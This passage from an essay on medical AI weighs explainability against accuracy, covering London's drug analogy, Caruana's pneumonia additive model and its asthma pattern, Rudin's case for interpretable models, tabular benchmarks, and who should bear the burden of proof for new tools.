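The point score misses five more patients and raises just as many false alarms. If the programme chooses it anyway because doctors can read it, those five patients suffer the consequences.

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". It is lethal because undetected disease can kill, and a prejudice because its holders have not checked whether simplicity benefits patients enough to make up for the loss. London allows that choosing the score would be reasonable if being able to read it helped doctors find more than five of the patients it had missed. The criticism also applies to people who prefer a doctor's judgment to a program that performs the same task more accurately.

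The example assumes that the black box is more accurate, which computer scientists dispute for many medical tasks. In the Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra expects such gaps in accuracy to persist, because simple models depend on human understanding of disease, and Mishra doubts that this understanding will grow as fast as data and computing power.

A patient may also prefer an explanation to better odds. Prince and Savulescu (2025), in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?*, imagine a woman who has had pelvic pain for ten years. A black box suggests a treatment that substantially reduced pain for 70% of patients in clinical trials, though nobody can say why it works. Her doctor proposes another treatment, with an explanation and a 50% chance of success. Prince and Savulescu would let her choose, since after ten years without answers she might want an explanation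 most, or she might want relief. London's criticism would apply to a rule that withheld the more effective treatment from every patient because nobody could explain it, but it does not apply to her choice, because she is choosing only for herself.

Prince and Savulescu conclude that accuracy and reliability are the only necessary conditions for using a black box, but are probably not sufficient. Whether its use is justified also depends on matters such as how serious the consequences are, whether the system is biased and how closely people supervise it.

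### Reliable or merely lucky

A tool can get a run of cases right by chance, so its users need grounds for expecting the next answer to be right. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, use reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, to explain what those grounds are. According to reliabilists, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. Most people trust their eyesight on this basis. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, had already applied the theory to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism.

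Durán and Jongsma imagine a black box called dose-AI that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Hospital staff are justified in trusting its next dose if the system is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The formal definition compares two systems that have both produced good results so far, one because it is reliable and the other by luck. The next result is more likely to be trustworthy if it comes from the reliable system. The staff therefore need evidence about which kind of system they have, and Durán and Jongsma list four sources of it:

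- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's answers with solutions they already know to be correct, and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result depends on the core features of the model or only on some simplification in it.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Developers draw on methods of designing and coding programs that have worked before, and avoid those that have failed.
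- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists evaluate the system and its results. This source interests Durán and Jongsma most, because medicine depends so heavily on experts.

People can gather this evidence without tracing how the program gets from input to output. Durán and Jongsma doubt that a second program built to explain the first would solve the problem, because the staff would then need a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a fair objection to post hoc explanations, but not to a point score, which doctors can read without a second program. Durán and Jongsma also weaken their position when they add transparency to the list of indicators and call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, because elsewhere in the article they say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

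Accuracy in a test does not prove reliability either. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.95 on a standard measure of how well a program separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than guessing, which they took as evidence that the original result was sound. Durán argues that the network's output still does not justify believing that someone is a criminal, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that no photograph shows.

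Durán therefore looks beyond technical performance to whether a program properly uses the relevant science, and whether other researchers have debated, tested and replicated its results. Validation in medicine needs the same care, because a test measures how often a program agrees with the labels, and a label may record what a doctor believed instead of what the patient had.

A tool may also be reliable in one place but not another. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best judgment. This disagreement shows why London wants tests in many settings, though it does not prove that the system was wrong.

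Even a reliable output does not settle what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, because the infection can kill. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both groups put safety first and accept the prediction, but they disagree about which risk to take. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. Doctors must still interpret the result and discuss it with the patient or, here, the parents.

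Holm similarly defends explanations by arguing that accuracy isn't enough for a decision, because even an accurate prediction doesn't include the patient's values. But an explanation of how the program reached its prediction wouldn't include them either, as Mary's case showed. Holm's stronger argument is about shared decision-making and uses Bjerring and Busch's example of the treatments ranked for Mary. Holm accepts that for some other decisions, validated accuracy may be enough to justify deferring to the system.

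### Accurate tools that doctors ignore

A correct prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) base their reply to London on this point. They accept that the comparison with drugs is a powerful argument against banning black boxes altogether. But they think a less accurate tool may sometimes do patients more good, because doctors understand it and are willing to use it.

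Hatherley and colleagues argue that if enough doctors prefer tools they can understand, designers have reason to build such tools, even if the preference is a prejudice. Their main evidence is research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. Aversion is most common among users who are experts in the field, have seen the program make a mistake, or find it opaque. Doctors may also care less about accuracy than developers assume. In one interview study, some participants wanted software only to point out suspicious areas on an image, which a pathologist would then examine anyway, and one said it didn't have to be very accurate.

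In the screening example, a little reluctance among doctors would reverse the result. The point score correctly flags 85 ill patients and the black box 90. If doctors follow up all the score's correct flags, the black box does worse once they ignore more than five of its correct flags, or about one in eighteen. More generally, the number of ill people a tool helps depends on its sensitivity multiplied by the share of its correct flags that doctors act on. If the point score caught only 60% of ill people, doctors would have to ignore more than a third of the black box's correct flags before the score did better.

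Hatherley and colleagues show that a less accurate tool could do more good, but not how often it would. To find out, researchers would have to measure how doctors use both the simpler and the more accurate tools, including how often they accept wrong advice from a tool they find easy to understand. The prospective trials that London recommends could do this, since a trial that measures patients' outcomes also captures the harm done when doctors ignore good advice. Their argument is a serious objection to choosing tools by their accuracy on stored records, but a much weaker one to London's full proposal, which judges tools by their effect on patients and allows simplicity to count if it helps them.

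Readable tools might have another benefit that a short trial wouldn't detect. *Critical Engagement*, an article from 2025, argues that doctors who understand how a model arrives at its recommendations can compare its approach with their own and improve their practice. That is a reason to prefer a readable tool when it is about as accurate as the alternatives. But to justify missing five patients now, supporters of the readable tool would need evidence of how much doctors learn and how many later patients benefit.

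### Refusing a patient a liver

Accuracy is also not enough when patients compete for treatment. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, accept that accurate predictions help hospitals do the most good with limited resources, but argue that the procedure for allocating those resources must also be fair. People should be able to check the grounds for a decision, look for bias and find out who is responsible, and a black box makes all of this harder.

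Their example is the allocation of livers for transplant. Most countries give priority to the patients at greatest risk of dying while they wait. Doctors usually estimate this risk with a formula called MELD, which uses three measurements from the patient's blood. The United Kingdom has adopted a more complex system that uses 28 facts about the donor and the recipient to predict in which patient a liver will last longest. This system is harder to explain than MELD, but people can still work out how much each fact contributes. Researchers have also built neural networks that predict the results of transplants more accurately, but these cannot show how much weight each fact received.

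Developers can remove details such as ethnicity, occupation or place of residence from the data, but a network may infer much the same information from a combination of medical facts. A test of accuracy won't reveal this problem. Suppose people from poorer districts lose their transplanted livers sooner because they are in worse health to begin with. A network that indirectly detects a patient's district may then predict more accurately, and so score better in validation. Many people would still think it unfair to refuse someone a liver because of where they live.

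In diagnosis, the same information would usually help the patient. If knowing the district helps a program detect a cancer, nobody else loses a treatment. The argument from fairness therefore applies mainly to rationing, which is where Rueda and colleagues direct it. They think accuracy may matter more than explainability when three livers are available for three or fewer compatible patients, because every patient can receive one.

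Even in rationing, requiring explanations can lead to avoidable deaths if the explainable system is less accurate. It may give a long-lasting liver to someone who soon dies of another cause, while a patient who could have lived for years goes without. Rueda and colleagues acknowledge this and cite studies in which people who had to choose between accuracy and explanations when allocating scarce treatments tended to choose accuracy. They call black boxes problematic for such decisions but do not rule them out.

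They also distinguish a prediction from the decision based on it. Health officials could publish and defend a rule for allocating livers, and use a black box only to estimate how long each transplant would last. They could also check its estimates for bias across groups. A patient who was refused could then challenge the rule, but would have little means of challenging the estimate, which might have decided the case. The demand for reasons is strongest here, because a hospital that refuses someone a life-saving organ owes them more than an assurance that the system is accurate on average.

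### What the comparison with drugs supports

Aspirin and lithium show only that doctors can responsibly use a tested treatment that they can't fully explain. Trials support many drugs of unknown mechanism, but many AI tools have no comparable evidence. In 2023 Hatherley and colleagues noted a lack of evidence that even the most accurate medical AI systems had improved patients' health. London would agree that such tools need trials. An untested black box is more like a drug that has just entered development than like aspirin, and most drugs at that stage fail.

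A program that recommends treatments makes many different claims, whereas a trial of lithium tests one drug for a particular condition. As Chan points out, a program might combine data from many trials and recommend a drug for an illness that none of them covered. The program's overall success rate would be weak evidence for that recommendation, because the rate might come almost entirely from common recommendations. London's rule that tools may perform only validated tasks would exclude untested recommendations, and also some of the discoveries that make such programs attractive.

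Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, raises a newer objection based on how AI differs from drugs. A drug's mechanism stays the same whether or not anyone understands it, but an adaptive AI system keeps changing as it receives new data, even after regulators have approved it. Its past success may therefore be weak evidence of how it will perform in future. Stier adds that a system with a fixed algorithm may still draw on new kinds of data. These differences are real, but they justify repeated testing more than explanations, since an explanation of an earlier version would also be out of date. Regulators could also require developers to keep the algorithm and its data sources fixed between releases, and to test each new version before releasing it.

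Stier also argues that a system's success in a population of patients cannot prove that it will benefit a particular patient. That is true of every drug, including those whose mechanism is well known. Stier thinks this matters little when doctors understand the mechanism but becomes hazardous when they know nothing about the algorithm. Stier is right about patients whose exceptional features a doctor could spot in an explanation, but overrates the protection that understanding a mechanism provides. The surgeons who performed radical mastectomies believed they understood how breast cancer returned, and it took trials on populations of women to show that they were wrong.

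## The case for models that can be read directly

In London's screening example, the hospital misses five more patients if it chooses the readable model. Computer scientists Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research and Cynthia Rudin of Duke University argue that hospitals often don't have to choose between accuracy and reasons, because developers who make the effort can often build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as a black box.

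### Sending pneumonia patients home

The best-known example supporting this position comes from the mid-1990s, when researchers from several institutions tested how well machine learning could predict pneumonia patients' risk of death. About one in ten of the patients in their records died. The aim was to help doctors admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. This would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

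*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts a study in which neural networks predicted patients' risk of death most accurately. On one set of patients, they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about the patient a fixed weight and adds up the results. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers still chose logistic regression because they judged the networks too risky to use on patients.

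They did so because of a third program, which was less accurate than the networks but produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know the opposite is true, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have withheld the care that had reduced it.

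The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they worried that they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive especially aggressive care, and a network might then recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could find its weight for asthma and change it.

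### A sum of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of these patients with an additive model, which is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. In simplified form, it looks like this:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(breathing rate) + …

Each f is a curve that shows how many points a patient receives for each value of one fact. Here the curves can bend, whereas in logistic regression they are all straight lines. The curve for age, for instance, is flat until about 50, rises slowly until 66 and then climbs steeply. Training builds the curves out of many small corrections, each based on a single fact. The program then searches the remaining errors for pairs of facts that matter in combination, such as age and cancer, and adds a term for each of the most useful pairs. People can view each of these pair terms as a heat map.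 The finished model had 46 terms for single facts and ten for pairs.

The total is in log-odds, a scale that the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) converts into a probability. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. An invented patient might score as follows:

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Rapid breathing | +0.75 |
| Asthma | −0.40 |
| **Total** | **−1.50** |

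This total gives a risk of 18%. If the hospital admits patients above 20%, this patient goes home. A doctor who reads the table will see that asthma has lowered the score and will object. Deleting the asthma term raises the total to −1.10 and the risk to 25%, so the patient is admitted. If experts instead decide that asthma should add 0.40 points, the risk becomes 33%. The developers can make this change once for all patients without retraining the model. Since each curve averages zero across the training patients, removing one does not push predictions up or down overall.

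The terms are faithful explanations because the model reaches its answer by adding them up. If the antibiotic program were additive, the doctor whose patient had taken paracetamol could look up how many points a fever would have added.

Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers of the 1990s had not noticed these two patterns, so their fear of further hidden faults seems to have been justified.

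The additive model also had the highest AUC of the five methods in the 2015 comparison, at 0.858. Boosted trees and random forests, two black box methods that combine many decision trees, scored 0.849 and 0.846, and logistic regression scored 0.843. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, which puts them roughly level with the additive model.

In a second test, the models predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The additive model again matched boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.783 against 0.784, but it had more than 4,000 terms, and nobody will check that many curves. Caruana and colleagues instead listed the six terms that had raised each patient's risk most. One patient's list began with 40 inpatient visits, 19 of them in the past year. Such a list helps a doctor understand one prediction, but it would reveal a fault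 like the asthma rule only if someone happened to look at an affected patient.

### Two readings of the asthma rule

London draws the opposite lesson from the pneumonia case. The prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and a hospital could use it to find groups who do badly under current practice and may need more treatment. It becomes dangerous only when someone uses it to decide who needs care. The records were inadequate for that decision for any patient, with or without asthma, because they omitted much of the treatment that affected survival. London argues that with fuller records, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. London's rule that a tool may be used only for what it has been validated to do would have ruled out using the prediction to decide who needs care.

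London is right about the source of the error, which limits what editing can achieve. The invented patient's risk was 25% or 33% depending on how the experts corrected the asthma term, and the records can't show which figure is better, because so few patients with asthma went without intensive care. Other curves may have the same fault. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. If so, the curve for age also mixes the effects of illness and care, but it looks less suspicious than a curve that shows asthma protecting people.

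Caruana and colleagues are right about how people discover such errors. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this one, since the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. A model that included the asthma rule would have scored better than one without it. The pattern would have held for new patients at the same hospitals as long as doctors treated them the same way, though Watson and colleagues call the correlation spurious and present it as an example of overfitting to an unrepresentative sample. London's prospective trial might have exposed the problem, but only after the model had sent some asthma patients home. London would want researchers to check the data before then, but in the 1990s they discovered what was wrong with it by reading a model trained on it.

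That model was not the one they were planning to use. Developers can always train a readable model on the same data to look for faults, even if the hospital will use a black box. This would catch patterns that both models learn, but it would miss any that only the black box can detect. Caruana (2017) is therefore stricter. In a talk, Caruana argued that a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, was not safe to use because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit it.

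### Rudin's argument against the trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that more accurate models are necessarily harder to interpret. The claim mainly concerns tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, blood pressure or number of previous admissions. On data like these, Rudin writes, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once the data are properly prepared.

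Part of the argument comes from Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. Comparisons on fixed data leave out this benefit. An oddly shaped curve for heart rate likewise led Caruana and colleagues to discover that no patient in the pneumonia records had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

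Rudin also explains why accurate and readable models should often exist. When data is limited, many different models will fit it almost equally well. Rudin calls these the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some models simple enough to read. This is a reason to look for one, though it doesn't guarantee that one exists for any particular disease.

Finding it can be hard. One approach is to have a program search for the model that minimises

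error + λ × number of terms

where λ is the amount of accuracy the developer would give up to remove one term. If λ is 0.01, the program keeps an extra term only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. A program called RiskSLIM solves a related problem for medical point scores, in which each factor must be worth a whole number of points between −10 and 10. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build such a score by hand before RiskSLIM helped. Rudin accepts that readable models take more expertise and computing time, but considers this cheap compared with the cost of a flawed model in a high-stakes decision.

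The Rashomon set also creates a problem for Rudin's position. If many models fit equally well, a doctor who reads one may see only one of several possible explanations. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that additive models trained in different ways can be equally accurate but show contradictory patterns. Models that used very few variables could also miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly. A model's curves still accurately show how it calculates risk, but they are weaker evidence about the disease. Caruana and colleagues also warn against reading the curves as causal, since a curve can change when developers add or remove another variable.

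Rudin proposes two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger would forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Neither would ban a black box that is clearly more accurate than the interpretable models, so the rules' effect depends on how often black boxes have that advantage.

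### The gap on tables of patient data

Later comparisons mostly supported Rudin's article. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

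Black boxes have since improved a good deal. The strongest are now tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. Given a new table in which some outcomes are known, such a model predicts the rest without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the October 2026 standings of TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets from many fields. In these standings, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a modern version of Caruana's additive model, and LightGBM is a widely used form of boosted trees.

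| Method | Readable | Elo score | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 33.8% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM | No | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |

The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, on average. The EBM is not far behind LightGBM, so Rudin's claim still holds up fairly well against the black boxes that were standard in 2018, but much less well against the newest ones. Elo scores reflect how often one method beats another. A lead of 703 points means that Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98% of datasets. When *TabArena* (2025) first appeared, the leading model was only 277 points ahead of the EBM, which corresponds to winning on about 83% of datasets.

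One model can outperform another in almost every comparison but only by a small margin, and the size of the margin matters more to patients than the number of wins. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. Given 1,000 pairs of people, each with one person who had the outcome and one who didn't, the black box would rank about 17 more pairs correctly. Whether that would save anyone depends on where doctors set the threshold for treatment and how many patients are close to it.

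A model's lead on a benchmark is also only a rough guide to how much it would benefit patients. On the pneumonia records, a model would have gained accuracy from the asthma rule and lost some when an expert corrected the rule. A black box that is better at finding such patterns would score higher on those records but be more dangerous if a hospital used it to decide whom to admit.

Watson and colleagues have a more general objection to proposals like Rudin's. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single technique is best for all problems, and conclude that forcing every dataset into one family of models is bound to fail. The theorem supports this less than they suggest, because it concerns all conceivable problems, most of which look nothing like medicine, and it counts as much against relying only on deep networks as against relying only on additive models. But they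 are right that, in practice, no one kind of model is best for every dataset. In the first TabArena results, the model with the highest overall score and the EBM were each the best on just one dataset.

Additive models are likely to fall furthest behind black boxes when many factors interact, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out. Suppose two drugs are harmful only in combination, and only to patients with failing kidneys. The danger depends on three facts, and a model limited to single facts and pairs cannot represent it exactly. Developers could add a term for all three if they knew about the danger, but a black box might find it without being told.

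Some models that count as readable are hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the heat maps for pairs of variables in models such as the EBM are often so irregular that nobody can check them against medical knowledge. Koike restricts each pair to a simple smooth shape. On six benchmarks, this came close to the accuracy of additive models with unrestricted pairs, so at least some of the irregular detail added little accuracy. A hospital that chooses an additive model for its readability should check that its doctors can interpret the curves.

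### Images and free text

A sum of curves works only if each input means the same thing in every case, which isn't true of the pixels in an image. The top left pixel may show skin in one photograph and hair in the next, so a curve for its brightness would be useless. Rudin concedes that deep learning has greatly improved accuracy on images, but argues that developers can still make a network's reasoning partly readable.

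Rudin's example is a network that identifies birds. During training it selects parts of the training images as prototypes, such as the typical head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes, and the weighted sum of the similarities determines the answer. A user can see how much each prototype contributed. Rudin reported that such networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were built from.

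A prototype network is less readable than a pneumonia score. The user can see that the network rated two throats as similar, but an ordinary deep network still calculates that similarity, and it may be based on colour, texture or lighting. A dermatologist could have the same problem with a mole that the network matched to a known melanoma. Comparable accuracy on birds doesn't show that prototype networks can match the best black boxes on medical scans.

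Language models, which generate text after training on huge collections of writing, are even harder to replace with a readable model. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (Kang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI in dementia care, proposes combining them with rules written by experts. In one example, a rule checks whether a patient has raised blood levels of two proteins, a low memory test score and no signs of blood vessel damage on a brain scan. If so, the rule outputs probable Alzheimer's disease, and a language model drafts a plan for further tests and treatment.

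Kang and colleagues take encouragement from PEIRS, an older system that added comments to laboratory reports. The pathologists who used it maintained its roughly 950 rules themselves. Kang and colleagues offer their combination as a design and do not measure how much the rules would reduce accuracy. In their example, a doctor could check every condition behind the diagnosis, but the treatment plan would still come from a black box.

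## Who should carry the burden of proof

Hospitals often have to decide whether to use a tool, explainable or not, before all the evidence is in. Until then, the side that carries the burden of proof loses. Watson and colleagues report that many people place this burden on machine learning because it is new. They don't explain why newness should matter so much, or what a developer would have to do to meet the burden.

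Whether the developer of a medical AI tool should carry the burden of proof depends on what the developer would have to prove. The developer could be required to explain how the tool reaches its outputs, to provide evidence that the outputs are usually right, or to provide evidence that patients fare better when their doctors use the tool.

A tool can meet one of these burdens but not another. The additive pneumonia model was readable and accurate on hospital records, yet its asthma rule could have harmed patients. Lithium helps patients, although nobody can fully explain how. Watson and colleagues want explanations, whereas London wants evidence of accuracy and benefit. They can agree that the burden of proof falls on a new tool and still disagree about whether a particular tool has met it.

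### What newness adds

A new tool has been used on few patients, so its failures may not have appeared yet. Suppose a hospital uses one on 300 patients and it seriously harms none of them. The rate of serious harm could still plausibly be as high as one in 100, according to a common statistical rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of patients. After 30,000 patients without serious harm, the highest plausible rate falls to one in 10,000. The burden of proof that comes from newness therefore shrinks as patients accumulate, provided that someone is looking for harm and that later patients resemble earlier ones.

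Later patients may not resemble earlier ones. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who cites a program for detecting diabetic eye disease. It outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but could not grade many images taken in poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand. The critic argues that doctors can often apply the results of drug trials in ordinary practice, whereas an AI model may do much worse at another hospital in the same city. In that sense, a tool is new at each hospital that adopts it. Blackman and Veerapen reply that such weaknesses would be revealed if developers disclosed how they built and trained the tool, and that a tool with plausible explanations can still fail in a new place.

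Scale is another reason for caution. A doctor who habitually misreads a certain rash harms only their own patients, and a colleague may correct the mistake. If every hospital in a region uses the same program, a patient who seeks a second opinion may get the same mistake again.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, doubt that scale justifies a special rule for machines. They point out that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and that high stakes call for strict scrutiny of people and machines alike. But this overlooks that every copy of a program makes the same mistake, whereas doctors' mistakes differ. On the other hand, developers who find the fault can correct it in every copy at once.

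Patients may also have nobody to hold responsible. The Dukakis Institute's *For Patients to Trust Medical AI, They Need to Understand It* describes consumers who feel they can't hold AI accountable for mistakes as they could a doctor. Watson and colleagues ask whether clinicians or data scientists should answer for a computer's misdiagnosis, and note that policy makers have reached no clear consensus on similar questions elsewhere. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need the threat of dismissal or disgrace because their motives can lead them astray, which isn't true of a program. That addresses deterrence, but an injured patient still needs compensation, and a law that made the developer or the hospital liable would help more than an explanation of the output.

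### What present care costs

Presuming against new tools means presuming in favour of present care, which often goes wrong. Watson and colleagues cite estimates that 12 million people a year are misdiagnosed in the United States, and that about six million of them could be harmed. They add that misdiagnosis accounts for nearly a third of preventable deaths in the United Kingdom. In 2023 David Newman-Toker of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues estimated that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables about 795,000 Americans a year.

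These figures show how much room there is for improvement, but not how many errors a particular tool would prevent. Some misdiagnoses happen because a patient never had the right test or nobody read the result, and a better reader of scans would not help. Still, the figures are evidence against treating delay as the safe choice. The patients an unused tool would have saved are easier to overlook because nobody can name them, whereas investigators can often identify the patients a faulty tool harmed.

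Watson and colleagues describe these figures as the harm of not using the best available tools, and use them to argue against restricting medicine to simpler algorithms. A hospital causes the same harm if it holds back an accurate black box until someone can explain it. Watson and colleagues want both explanations and the benefits of early use, but don't say which a hospital should choose when it can't have both.

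### The burden as a threshold

The reasons for and against caution can be weighed in one calculation. Let p be the probability that a tool is sound, meaning that patients fare better with it than with present care. Let B be the benefit if the tool is sound and H the harm if it isn't. The expected value of adopting the tool is

p × B − (1 − p) × H

and this is greater than zero when

p > H / (B + H)

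Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound tool would save five lives a year at one hospital and an unsound one would cause 20 extra deaths. The hospital should adopt the tool only if the probability that it is sound exceeds 20/25, or 0.8. Monitoring that catches faults early might reduce the extra deaths to five, which would lower the threshold to 0.5. The threshold also falls if present care is so poor that a sound tool would save many more people.

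| Situation | Benefit if sound (B) | Harm if not (H) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 5 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Close monitoring | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| No monitoring, more lives to save | 20 | 20 | 0.5 |

If the hospital's staff estimate p at 0.7, they should reject the unmonitored tool in the first row, because it would result in 2.5 more deaths a year on average. They should accept the same tool with close monitoring, because it would then save two lives a year on average.

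On this approach, a tool's newness matters only because people know less about it, which may keep p low, and because undiscovered faults may make H large. Good evidence removes both problems, however new the tool is.

An explanation can raise p by exposing something like the asthma rule so that developers can correct it, or lower H by helping doctors reject bad advice. An explanation that does neither gives the hospital no better reason to adopt the tool. Monitoring or further testing might achieve the same effect without one. Mishra similarly asks what purpose an explanation would serve and whether an alternative could serve it, and thinks people now accept the need for explanations almost as dogma.

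The formula treats a tool as either sound or unsound, although a real tool may help most patients and harm a few. It also leaves out fairness, which mattered in the case of the livers. Someone also has to estimate p, and a developer who profits from sales has a motive to estimate it generously. The developer also usually has the most information about the tool. These are good reasons to make developers supply evidence of accuracy and benefit, and to have someone else check it, even without a general presumption against new technology.

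The hospital might also do better to test the tool before adopting it, even if the tool passes the threshold, provided the trial is quick and decisive enough. Suppose a one-year trial would settle whether the monitored tool is sound, and the hospital would otherwise never find out. Adopting the tool immediately saves two lives a year on average. Waiting saves none in the first year, apart from any saved in the trial, but then saves 3.5 a year on average, because the hospital will use the tool only if it is sound. By the end of the third year, waiting has saved an average of seven lives and immediate adoption six.

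### Asking more of machines than of doctors

Zerilli and colleagues argue that requiring AI to explain its predictions is a double standard, because it demands a kind of transparency that human decision makers can't provide. One proposal they criticize came from a committee of the British House of Lords, which in 2018 wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as medicine, "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy".

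The reasons people give for a decision are not a record of what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues cite research showing that people are often mistaken about their own motives and make up explanations afterwards. Even judges who try hard to be impartial can be influenced by hostile press coverage. Listeners also don't demand much of a reason. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone go ahead of them at a photocopier if the person added the nearly empty reason "because I have to make copies".

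Zerilli and colleagues think machines should explain their decisions in the same way people do. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who separates explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires from explaining it by a system's design or its physics. A doctor who says "I suspect a clot because her leg is swollen and she has just had surgery" gives the first kind of explanation, and patients don't ask for the state of the doctor's neurons as well. A program could give a similar explanation by, for instance, listing the factors that counted for and against its conclusion or stating what would have changed it.

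They would also set standards according to what is at stake, not whether a person or a program decides. In medical screening, both would need proper accreditation and regular performance checks. The one exception they allow is that regulators could hold AI to a higher standard, to get the best out of it, if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the argument in two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and if so, it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument because AI may be opaque in a different way from people. This is a good objection in medicine. Doctors have had similar training and know the mistakes their colleagues tend to make, but few would have guessed that the model at Mount Sinai was recognising the X-ray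 machine.

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard. Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. Its stability software relied heavily on a single sensor and pushed the nose down when that sensor failed. Engineers could not learn what to fix from an explanation in Dennett's first way, such as that the software "believed" the plane was climbing. They had to know about the design. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can inspect and change software more easily than a brain, which makes them more responsible for how it behaves. They conclude that people should hold software to a higher standard by default, though the drawbacks of doing so could sometimes outweigh this reason.

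The crash shows that engineers and accident investigators need access to a system's design, but not that every user needs an explanation of every output. A test with a deliberately broken sensor could also have revealed the fault. In medicine, the example supports giving inspectors full access to a tool and its records more than it supports giving every doctor an explanation of every diagnosis.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that the outputs of some networks can't be explained by ordinary reasons. A network that recognises dogs may depend on a complicated combination of pixel values that matches no human concept, such as ears or fur. A list of its most important factors would mean nothing to a user, and a simplified version might not reflect what the network does. They conclude that people must look to the network's design for an explanation. But, as with the skin cancer network, a full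 list of the weights would not tell a doctor why it gave a particular answer. If there are no reasons for a network's answers that a doctor could understand, its developers can't meet the burden to explain them, but they can prove that the network works or build a different model.

A consistent standard would still be demanding for machines. Doctors must pass examinations, practise under supervision before they work alone, and answer questions about their decisions. They do not have to describe the brain processes behind a diagnosis. The equivalent for a tool would be thorough testing, a period of supervised use and, where the model makes this possible, a list of the facts that influenced its output.

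### How well people understand their doctors

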